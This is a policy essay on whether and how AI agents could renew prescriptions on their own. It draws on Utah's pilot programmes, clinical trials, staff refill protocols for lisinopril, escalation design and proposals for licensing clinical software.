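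The agent's recommendation may also sway the reviewer. In the AMIE study, reviewers accepted nearly all of the AI's messages, even though independent physicians often disagreed with the resulting decisions. Utah could test for this with little extra work by having some reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. It could also add a few test cases with a known danger, such as a patient on apixaban who mentions black stools, and count how many the reviewers stop.

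### Testing against the disease

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a screening decision about diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photographed the patient's eyes, and the software returned either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to screen her again in a year.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports on 900 people with diabetes enrolled at ten sites. The trial compared the software's answers with those of specialists at an independent reading centre, who graded more detailed images of the same eyes, rather than with a primary care doctor's opinion. The researchers set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in advance.

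Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had disease serious enough to refer. The software caught 173 of them (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Even with 198 cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could have been below the goal. If 5% of renewal patients need a doctor, a sample of 250 contains only about 12 of them, so its estimate of sensitivity would be much less precise.

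The system missed about one in eight people with the disease. That miss rate would be alarming in an agent that renews blood thinners, but it is easier to accept here because the disease usually progresses slowly, patients should have another test a year later, and many of them had not been getting eye examinations at all.

IDx is now Digital Diagnostics, its system is now LumineticsCore, and the FDA has cleared competing products. Researchers have also tested what happens to patients. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people to either an AI examination during a diabetes appointment or a referral for an ordinary eye examination. All of the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the others. Of the 25 in the AI group with an abnormal result, 16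 then saw an eye specialist.

An agent that adjusts insulin is closer to one that renews prescriptions. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that randomly assigned 32 adults to a voice agent or standard care for eight weeks. The agent, which ran on a smart speaker, asked patients about their blood sugar and insulin use, then told them how much insulin to take under a protocol set by clinicians.

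| | Voice agent | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients whose blood sugar came under control | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

This is good evidence that the agent helped, because the trial measured patients' blood sugar. If the patients with the agent did better, it hardly matters whether a doctor would have chosen the same dose each morning. But 16 people are far too few to establish safety. Even if none of them had a dangerous fall in blood sugar, the true rate could be as high as 17%.

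Frequent adjustment also makes this task unusually well suited to an agent, because a patient's next reading shows whether the last change worked. A renewal agent may get no feedback for 90 days. Two of the investigators, Nayak and Vakili, co-founded the company UpDoc to develop the approach. Pavelle also points to Advocate, a federal research programme to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease.

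A renewal service could run a similar trial by randomly assigning patients to the agent or the usual refill process, then comparing missed doses, blood pressure and hospital admissions. Few blood pressure patients have a serious complication in any three-month period, so the trial would need thousands of people to detect a difference in harm. It would need far fewer to find out whether patients got their tablets sooner and whether their blood pressure was better.

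### How a nurse earns the same trust

Before a nurse gives flu vaccines alone, an experienced colleague typically watches her do the task several times, asks her some questions and signs a form. She does not have to complete 250 supervised cases. The requirements are heavier for wider authority. For example, a British pharmacist must complete at least 90 hours of supervised practice before prescribing independently.

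These sign-offs are very weak statistical evidence. Ten faultless observations are compatible with an error rate of 26%. The South African nurses who missed so many severely ill children had all completed a course in the protocol they were using.

Employers accept a short sign-off for a nurse partly because it follows years of training, examinations and a licence. Her assessor can also ask her why she did something and what she would do if the patient were pregnant. A nurse who can explain the danger of bleeding will usually act on it. It is much less safe to assume this of a language model, which can describe a danger sign correctly and then carry on with the task.

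The number of patients matters too. A nurse who makes one harmful mistake per 1,000 renewals and handles 20 each working day will make four or five in a year. An agent with the same error rate that handles 720 a day will make about 263. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence about the agent even if it makes mistakes no more often than she does.

In one respect, that evidence is easier to collect for an agent than for a nurse, because every copy of the same version uses the same model and instructions. 3,000 reviewed cases from ten clinics can therefore all count towards one judgement about the agent, while the same number from ten nurses would give only 300 for each nurse.

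### After the reviewer steps back

Sampling 5–10% of renewals can show whether average quality has changed, but it is a poor way to find rare mistakes. If five of a service's 1,000 monthly renewals are dangerous, a 10% random sample would include at least one of the five in 41% of months, and a 5% sample in 23%. The reviewer would still have to recognise it. The company could find more dangerous renewals by always reviewing certain kinds, such as those for blood thinners or for patients who reported a new symptom, and a random sample of the rest.

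The agent will also change. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that it knows which escalations physicians considered overly cautious. Suppose the next version no longer makes any of those 87 escalations per 1,000 requests, but also fails to make 19 of the 193 that were appropriate. A company that reported only overall agreement with the first physician could present the change as an improvement from 85% to 92%, even though the share of needed escalations caught would fall from 75% to 67%.

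TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original received. Doctronic's contract sets its review phases by number of patients, regardless of which version of the software they used. A safer rule would restart full review after any change that could affect who gets escalated. The company could shorten the new review by running the new version on stored cases and having physicians review every case where the two versions' decisions differed.

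The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies whose pilots start new treatment, including Nolla, to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the platform then returns to full physician review. That is a good rule, but it works only if someone connects the event to the prescription. A woman who has a bleeding ulcer six weeks after a renewal may go to a hospital where no one has heard of the pilot. To find such cases, the company would have to contact patients itself or link its records to hospital admissions, including for patients whose renewals the agent and the physician both approved.

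## Which parts of human protocols carry over to an AI agent?

Most of a nurse's protocol carries over to an AI agent, including the drug list, the age limits and the dates of required tests. The parts that don't carry over rely on someone examining the patient or feeling uneasy about her. Lisinopril is a good test case because clinics have let nurses and pharmacists renew it for years, and it is on Doctronic's formulary.

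### How staff renew lisinopril

UCSF's *Medication Refill Standing Order* (2011) delegates refill approval to nurses and pharmacists. A patient on lisinopril needs a blood pressure check and tests for potassium and creatinine every year and after any dose change. Creatinine shows how well the kidneys are working, and lisinopril can raise potassium enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. She must also have had a primary care visit in the past 12 months, and online visits don't count. If she is overdue for a visit, staff can approve up to three months' supply while she arranges one. If she is overdue for a test, they can order it themselves and approve a refill in the meantime.

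The order is stricter than Utah's pilots about some drugs. Staff, including nurses, must send requests for oral steroids, COX-2 inhibitors and antidepressants to a prescriber. In Utah, Doctronic's agent may renew prednisone (a steroid) and celecoxib (a COX-2 inhibitor), and Legion Health's agent renews antidepressants.

CorHealth Ontario's *Hypertension Therapy*, a template for Canadian clinics, lets trained staff adjust blood pressure drugs as well as renew them. It excludes patients under 18, those with blood pressure below 100/60, and those who need more than three blood pressure drugs. Neither protocol lists pregnancy or angioedema (a dangerous swelling of the face, lips, tongue or throat) as a reason not to take lisinopril, although both are standard reasons. CorHealth's template refers staff to the manufacturer's product monograph and requires them to have read it.

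Penn Medicine, a health system that processes about 11 million refills a year, has turned rules like these into checks in its record software. *Leveraging and Improving Refill Protocols at Your Health System* divides them into date rules, such as a test in the past year, and value rules, such as a potassium result within limits. About 72% of the requests covered by a protocol pass every rule, and a nurse can approve those with a provider's cosignature. If a request fails a date rule, a nurse or medical assistant can prepare the test order or book the visit before a provider signs. If it fails a value rule, it goes straight to a provider. An agent could use the same division, because an overdue test mainly needs someone to arrange it, while a high potassium result needs a clinical decision.

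There is little evidence on how safe these refill protocols are, so an agent that copies one is not copying something with a proven safety record. Penn did not measure whether its rules reduced harm to patients. A study at UC San Diego Health, described by Medication Review Inc. (2025), compared the year before a pharmacist-run refill service with the year after, but it was about physicians' workload. Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacist Integration Into Refill Workflows Reduces Provider Burnout and Catches Safety Risks* (2026) describes pharmacists noticing that patients on metformin had no recent kidney test, which is encouraging but only anecdotal. The trials in which nurses and pharmacists controlled blood pressure as well as doctors did are much stronger evidence, but those staff saw their patients repeatedly.

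### A rule for staff

This invented rule combines the published protocols with the standard warnings about pregnancy and angioedema. A physician would have to approve it and set the exact limits.

1. Renew lisinopril only for adults with high blood pressure, at the dose they already take.
2. Refer anyone who takes more than three blood pressure drugs.
3. Check that the patient has had a primary care visit in the past 12 months.
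4. Take her blood pressure. Refer her if either figure is below 100/60 or above her target.
5. Check that her potassium and creatinine results are less than 12 months old, more recent than any change of dose, and within the physician's limits.
6. Do not renew if she is or might be pregnant. Arrange for a prescriber to speak to her the same day.
7. Do not renew if she has ever had angioedema. Call an ambulance if she has it now.
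8. Refer her if she has a possible side effect, such as faintness, or takes something that may interact with lisinopril.
9. If the only problem is an overdue visit or test, supply up to three months and arrange it.
10. Refer any patient who worries you.

### The same rule for an agent

| Clause | Does it carry over? | Version for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Age, drug, dose, number of drugs | Yes | Check age against photo ID, and the rest against the pharmacy record |
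| 3. Recent visit | Yes, if the agent can see the date | Treat an unconfirmed visit as overdue |
| 4. Blood pressure | No | Use a recent reading by a pharmacist or nurse, or a home reading with a photo of the monitor |
| 5. Blood tests | Yes, if the agent can see the results | Have code check both the date and the value |
| 6. Pregnancy | Partly | Ask directly; escalate the same day on "yes" or "not sure" |
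| 7. Angioedema | Partly | Ask about any such swelling, whatever the patient thinks caused it; escalate on "yes" or "not sure", and tell her to call an ambulance if it is happening now |
| 8. Side effects and other drugs | Partly | Ask about each listed symptom; check the pharmacy record; ask separately about drugs bought without a prescription |
| 9. Overdue visit or test | Yes, with a tighter limit | Supply 30 days, once, if no other clause requires escalation |
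| 10. Worry | No | Needs a replacement |

The first few clauses compare recorded facts with fixed limits, which ordinary code can do without the language model. But a nurse may add something the written rule leaves out. UCSF's order requires a potassium test within the year but sets no limit for the result. A nurse who saw a potassium of 6.2, well above normal, would not approve the refill just because the test was recent, but a program that followed the order literally would. The agent's version therefore has to include a limit.

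The rules need to state what the agent does by default when a test result is missing. Clause 9 does this, but the agent also has to count how often it has used that default for each patient. If it could give three months' supply each time a test was overdue, a patient could go a year without the test by asking four times. A nurse would probably notice by the second request that the test still hadn't been done.

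The agent also has to distinguish a search that found no test from one that failed. Suppose the connection to the laboratory breaks for an afternoon. If the agent treats every test as overdue, it will give a 30-day supply to patients whose results on file show dangerously high potassium, and if it escalates every request, it will overload the physicians' queue. It should hold the requests and search again, escalating only those that can't wait, such as one from a patient who has run out of tablets.

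### Blood pressure without a cuff

David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, points out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril and Doctronic's system can't. Measuring it is the most useful thing anyone could do for the hypothetical 61-year-old who feels faint, because a reading of 96/58 suggests that her dose is too high, while 150/90 suggests another cause.

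An agent can ask a patient to take her blood pressure at home, but it can't see whether she follows the correct steps. NACHC's *Standing Order for Hypertension Care* (2025), written for American community health centres, has staff seat the patient for five minutes, place the cuff, support her arm at heart level and ask her not to talk. An agent can only give her these instructions. A photo of the monitor would confirm the numbers but not whose they were. Some patients don't own a monitor.

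It may be better to give this clause back to a person. The patient has to get her tablets from a pharmacy anyway, so the agent could make the renewal conditional on a reading there. The pharmacist would call the physician if the reading was outside the limits. This would take a few minutes of the pharmacist's time, which someone would have to pay for, and it wouldn't work for tablets sent by post.

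### Answers a patient can get wrong

A nurse also relies on what patients tell her about pregnancy, swelling and other drugs, but she can often check their answers against the chart. The agent should check answers against records wherever it can. The pharmacy record will show prescribed naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, but not ibuprofen bought at a supermarket, so the agent has to ask about painkillers even when the record lists none.

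The wording of a question can prevent some mistakes. If the agent asks whether lisinopril has ever caused swelling, a patient whose lips swelled last month may answer "no" because she blames a plate of prawns. She is more likely to answer correctly if the agent asks whether her face, lips, tongue or throat have ever swollen for any reason. Similarly, "What was your last reading, and when did you take it?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Is your blood pressure under control?"

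Some patients will change an answer to get their tablets. If a patient reports a blood pressure of 162/95, learns that a doctor has to call her, then starts again and reports 138/85, the agent should escalate. The doctor can find out whether the first reading was a mistake. Software can catch such changes more reliably than a busy clinic, provided it stores answers from abandoned chats.

### What replaces a nurse's concern?

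The last clause of the staff rule is the hardest to adapt. UCSF's order lets a nurse or pharmacist question any refill and refer it, and the Scottish Pharmacy First guidance tells a concerned pharmacist to withhold supply even when no exclusion applies. The instruction "refer any patient who worries you" has no clear meaning for a language model, because nobody knows what in the model would correspond to worry.

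Some of what staff call judgement is a set of unwritten rules, which an agent can use once someone writes them down. A family doctor writing for the American Academy of Family Physicians realised that an employee could guess fairly well which refills the doctor would approve, and decided to write down the reasons. But the doctor also worried about listing gabapentin as safe to refill with nerve pain in mind, then finding that staff had refilled it for a patient with epilepsy and bipolar disorder who was taking it at the wrong rate. A list of approved drugs would not catch this problem because it doesn't include the details of each patient's case.

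A developer could replace the nurse's concern with the model's uncertainty score, so that the agent escalates whenever its estimated chance of error passes a cutoff. The clinic could then measure how well the score works and adjust the cutoff to fit the doctor's hours, which are both hard to do with a nurse's intuition. In the Ugandan epilepsy study, the model agreed with doctors much more often when its confidence was high.

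But the score estimates whether the model's decision is wrong given the information it has, while a nurse can also be worried by something that isn't in that information. Suppose 200 patients type exactly the same reassuring answers and have identical records, but two of them are grey and short of breath. A nurse who met the patients could pick out those two, but the model has no basis for giving them a different score, so any cutoff escalates all 200 or none.

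The table gives some plausible results for five invented patients. The fixed stops are the listed answers and results that always require escalation.

| Patient | Fixed stops | Uncertainty score | Nurse who meets her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a potassium of 6.2 and feels well | Catch her | May catch her | Catches her if she opens the result |
| Had swollen lips last month and blames prawns | Catch her if the question covers any cause | Misses her if the model is sure it was an allergy to prawns | May also believe it was the prawns |
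| Mentions a new salt substitute that contains potassium | Miss her unless it is on the list | May catch her | May catch her |
| Gives normal answers but is grey and short of breath | Miss her | Misses her | Probably catches her |
| Has lost kidney function since a normal test ten months ago, with no symptoms | Miss her | Misses her | Misses her |

The score alone would miss the second patient, because a model that is confidently wrong will not escalate, and lowering the cutoff far enough to include her could mean escalating almost everyone. A fixed stop for facial swelling applies however confident the model is. The third patient shows that fixed stops alone aren't enough either, since no list is complete, and adding every conceivable danger would send far too many healthy patients to a doctor.

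Using both the stops and the score can catch more patients than using either alone, but only if each catches some patients the other misses. Suppose that in the hypothetical clinic, the stops and the score each catch 30 of the 50 patients who need a doctor and each also escalate 60 of the 950 who don't.

| How the two overlap | Caught, of the 50 who need a doctor | Escalated needlessly | Total escalated |
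|---|---|---|---|
| They flag the same patients | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| They are independent | 42 | 116 | 158 |

The doctor has time for 240 cases, so she could manage either total. The true overlap would probably be somewhere in between, and the clinic would have to measure it. In Zheng and colleagues' audit, a program with written rules worked at least as well without the model's stated confidence, so that confidence score may add little if the model is poor at judging its own uncertainty.

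The combination is also easier to defend when something goes wrong. If the agent renews lisinopril for a woman who has reported angioedema, anyone can see that it broke a rule. If it renews the drug for a woman whose estimated risk was 1.9%, just under the 2% cutoff, the clinic can only point to how well the cutoff has worked for other patients. A clinic should therefore use fixed stops for known dangers it can't accept missing, and the score for the rest.

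The score should only add escalations. It may be used to send a patient to a doctor after she has passed every stop, but it must never be used to approve a renewal that a stop has blocked, however confident the model is. The judgement clause for staff also only lets them add escalations.

For lisinopril, the agent's version of clause 10 could require escalation if any of these is true:

- the patient asks for a person or says that she is worried;
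- she mentions a new symptom, drug, diagnosis or hospital visit that isn't on a list of harmless ones;
- a separate check finds that something is missing or contradictory;
- the model's estimated chance of error is above the cutoff;
- the pharmacist who supplies the tablets is concerned.

Under the second condition, the physician lists problems that are safe to ignore, such as a cold or a stubbed toe, rather than trying to name every danger as the usual red flag list does. Everything else goes to a doctor. This will cause a lot of over-escalation at first, but the list can grow as physicians review cases. The separate check will also raise false alarms. In a study by You and colleagues, a model asked directly whether it had enough information noticed nearly every gap but also reported many that weren't there.

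The last condition keeps some human judgement in the process. Doctronic's contract already lets pharmacists send a renewal back to a physician. A pharmacist may notice that the patient is grey and short of breath, but not if a relative collects the tablets.

### Should the agent have to see the health record?

Clauses 3 and 5 work only if the agent can see the dates of visits and the results of tests. Doctronic's agent uses a pharmacy record, which shows what the patient has received but not her potassium. In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three options:

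| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
| A. Require it | Renew only after retrieving the patient's record from another provider, or after a free telehealth appointment on her first or second visit |
| B. Encourage it | Recommend one of these, and record her reason if she declines |
| C. Leave it | Nothing new |

The office recommended option B for three reasons. It expected option A to add only a little safety, it thought that under option B the agent would know roughly as much as whoever approves a refill in several ordinary settings, and it wanted the data the pilot would produce, including patients' reasons for declining. It also warned that option A could restrict access, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It cited an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed.

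The concern about access is reasonable, but 22% overstates the problem. Under option A, a patient without a record could still attend the free appointment, so the rule would exclude only people who couldn't or wouldn't either provide a record or attend. The estimate of deaths covers every reason for not taking medicine, including cost and forgetfulness, which easier renewals wouldn't fix.

The comparison with ordinary refills is also weaker for long-term drugs. A pharmacist's emergency refill in Utah covers 30 days or the amount last supplied. Doctronic's pilot manages chronic disease, and the office acknowledged that a patient's history matters most in that work.

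The office expected so little extra safety from option A because physicians were reviewing every renewal and the formulary excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The first reason no longer applies once the agent acts alone. Lisinopril is a problem for the second, because the UCSF, CorHealth and NACHC protocols all require regular potassium and creatinine tests for patients like the 61-year-old.

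A week later, Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) backed the medical board's call to suspend the pilot. The consumer group argued that a renewal often requires individual judgement about problems such as overdue laboratory work and new side effects. Under Option B, these problems can still be missed, because a patient who declines to share her record can still get the renewal. The office expected patients to give "no clinical need" as one reason for declining, and a patient whose kidney function had fallen without noticeable symptoms would probably give that reason.

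Even with the whole record, an agent could make mistakes. Records can be incomplete or out of date, and a model may misread them, as the simpler Ugandan system did with old medications.

It would be better to require the particular results that each drug needs, wherever they come from. The office's memorandum already moves in this direction for some drugs:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
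| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Questions about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new interacting drugs and procedures before every refill, with escalation on any "yes"; a first fill of 30 days; a physician visit at about day 90 |
| Prednisone, long-term | A physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards |
| Steroids, short courses | No autonomous renewal |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for blood pressure | A basic metabolic panel on file within 30 days of the first refill; a physician visit at day 90 |

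These rules are much more useful than Doctronic's general triggers, because a reviewer can check whether the agent followed them. A basic metabolic panel includes potassium and creatinine, the tests that staff protocols require for lisinopril. It is hard to see why the agent should need the panel for chlorthalidone but not for lisinopril. A patient without a recent result could receive a single 30-day supply while she gets a blood test, so she would not have to go without tablets.

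### When one line is wrong

Suppose the agent's code for clause 5 mistakenly reads the date a doctor ordered the potassium test instead of the date the laboratory reported it. If 5% of patients never went for the test, the agent will wrongly pass 50 of every 1,000 lisinopril requests. The physicians who audit the renewals may not notice the mistake if their summary says "potassium test: current".

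Staff misread rules too, but usually not all in the same way. Suppose ten nurses each handle 100 renewals a month, and each has a 10% chance of misunderstanding a clause. One agent handles all 1,000, with a 10% chance that its version of the clause is wrong. On average, the clause goes wrong for 100 patients in both cases, but the risk of a large failure is very different:

| | Ten nurses | One agent |
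|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody gets the wrong rule | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that at least half the patients do | About 1 in 600 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that every patient does | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

This assumes that the nurses make mistakes independently. A badly written protocol can mislead all of them, as England's flow chart could have when it left out diabetes. But one nurse may still notice that the rule makes no sense and tell the others, while a hundred copies of the same agent will apply it the same way.

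An agent's mistake is easier to correct, however. If the clinic records which version of the rule produced each renewal, it can find and contact all the affected patients, whereas it would be very hard to find every patient affected by one nurse's misunderstanding. A corrected rule also takes effect for everyone at once.

Changes to the rule need as much care as the original. UCSF's order took effect in July 2011 and had been amended four times by the following March. With an agent, a mistake in an amendment could affect every patient on the same day. The clinic should rerun stored cases, test the new version on invented patients just above and just below each limit, and then use it for a small share of requests before using it for all of them.

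### A licence for software

A nurse who renews lisinopril under a physician's protocol also has her own licence, which she can lose. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing clinical AI in a similar way, rather than regulating it only as a medical device. Under the scheme described in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, an AI system would pass examinations, complete a supervised "residency" and receive a licence for particular functions and patients. It would take updated tests every year. A digital licensing board could put it on probation, require changes or revoke its licence.

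This fits the lisinopril rule quite well, because the licence would define what the agent may do and for whom. It would also address software changes better than Doctronic's contract does. But Bressman and colleagues were not arguing for rapid autonomy. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls Utah's approach a flawed regulatory playbook.

Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, goes much further. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that version 2.1 would license a company to provide clinical services through AI, including fully autonomous AI. If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The institute argues that nurse practitioners and physician assistants also advanced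 through supervised practice and continuous improvement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa this year.

The comparison with nurse practitioners is incomplete because each nurse practitioner has to qualify individually. An automatic licence also exposes patients to the risks of a slow review. If a state needed six months to test an agent's escalation rules, it would have to let the agent start treating people after three months, before it had finished testing.

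The physician Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, objects that a physician's licence binds someone who can be "examined, disciplined and asked to explain a choice". The Cicero bill would license a company while software made the decisions, and would shield the company's medical director from automatic professional liability for those decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA) also rejects the idea of an AI physician in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. The AMA's governance framework uses the word "licensure" only for permission to operate in a defined clinical capacity.

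Disciplining an AI agent can serve some of the same purposes as disciplining a nurse. A board can stop every copy of a dangerous agent by suspending it, but can't easily stop every nurse who practices in the same dangerous way. The board might hesitate, though, because suspension would also cut off every patient who relies on the agent. Investigators can't always trust a model's explanation of its decision, but they can rerun the case with one fact changed, which they can't do with a nurse.

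Deterrence is the main difficulty in carrying human protocols over to an agent. A nurse has a personal reason to refer a patient who worries her, because ignoring the worry could end her career. The threat of losing a licence doesn't deter an agent in the same way, so the penalty has to affect the people who build and run it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewal decisions in the pilot. A licence would mean little if a company could keep terms like these. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial on Bressman's proposal, describes defining the responsible parties as one of the main challenges.

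Utah is considering a way to assign responsibility without giving the AI a licence. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the state's AI office published draft legislation on 24 November. One category in the draft is a "directive" system, which acts before a clinician reviews the case but follows an approved written protocol. An agent that follows the lisinopril rule is close to this category. A directive system could operate only under a mitigation agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

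The draft would treat anyone who controls such a system as a health care provider, and a patient could recover full damages from any one controller. Controllers would include the developer and anyone with the authority or practical ability to configure or disable the system. Depending on how courts read "configure", this might include the physician who sets the potassium limit in clause 5. That would give the physician a strong reason to get the limit right, but it could also discourage physicians from writing these rules at all.
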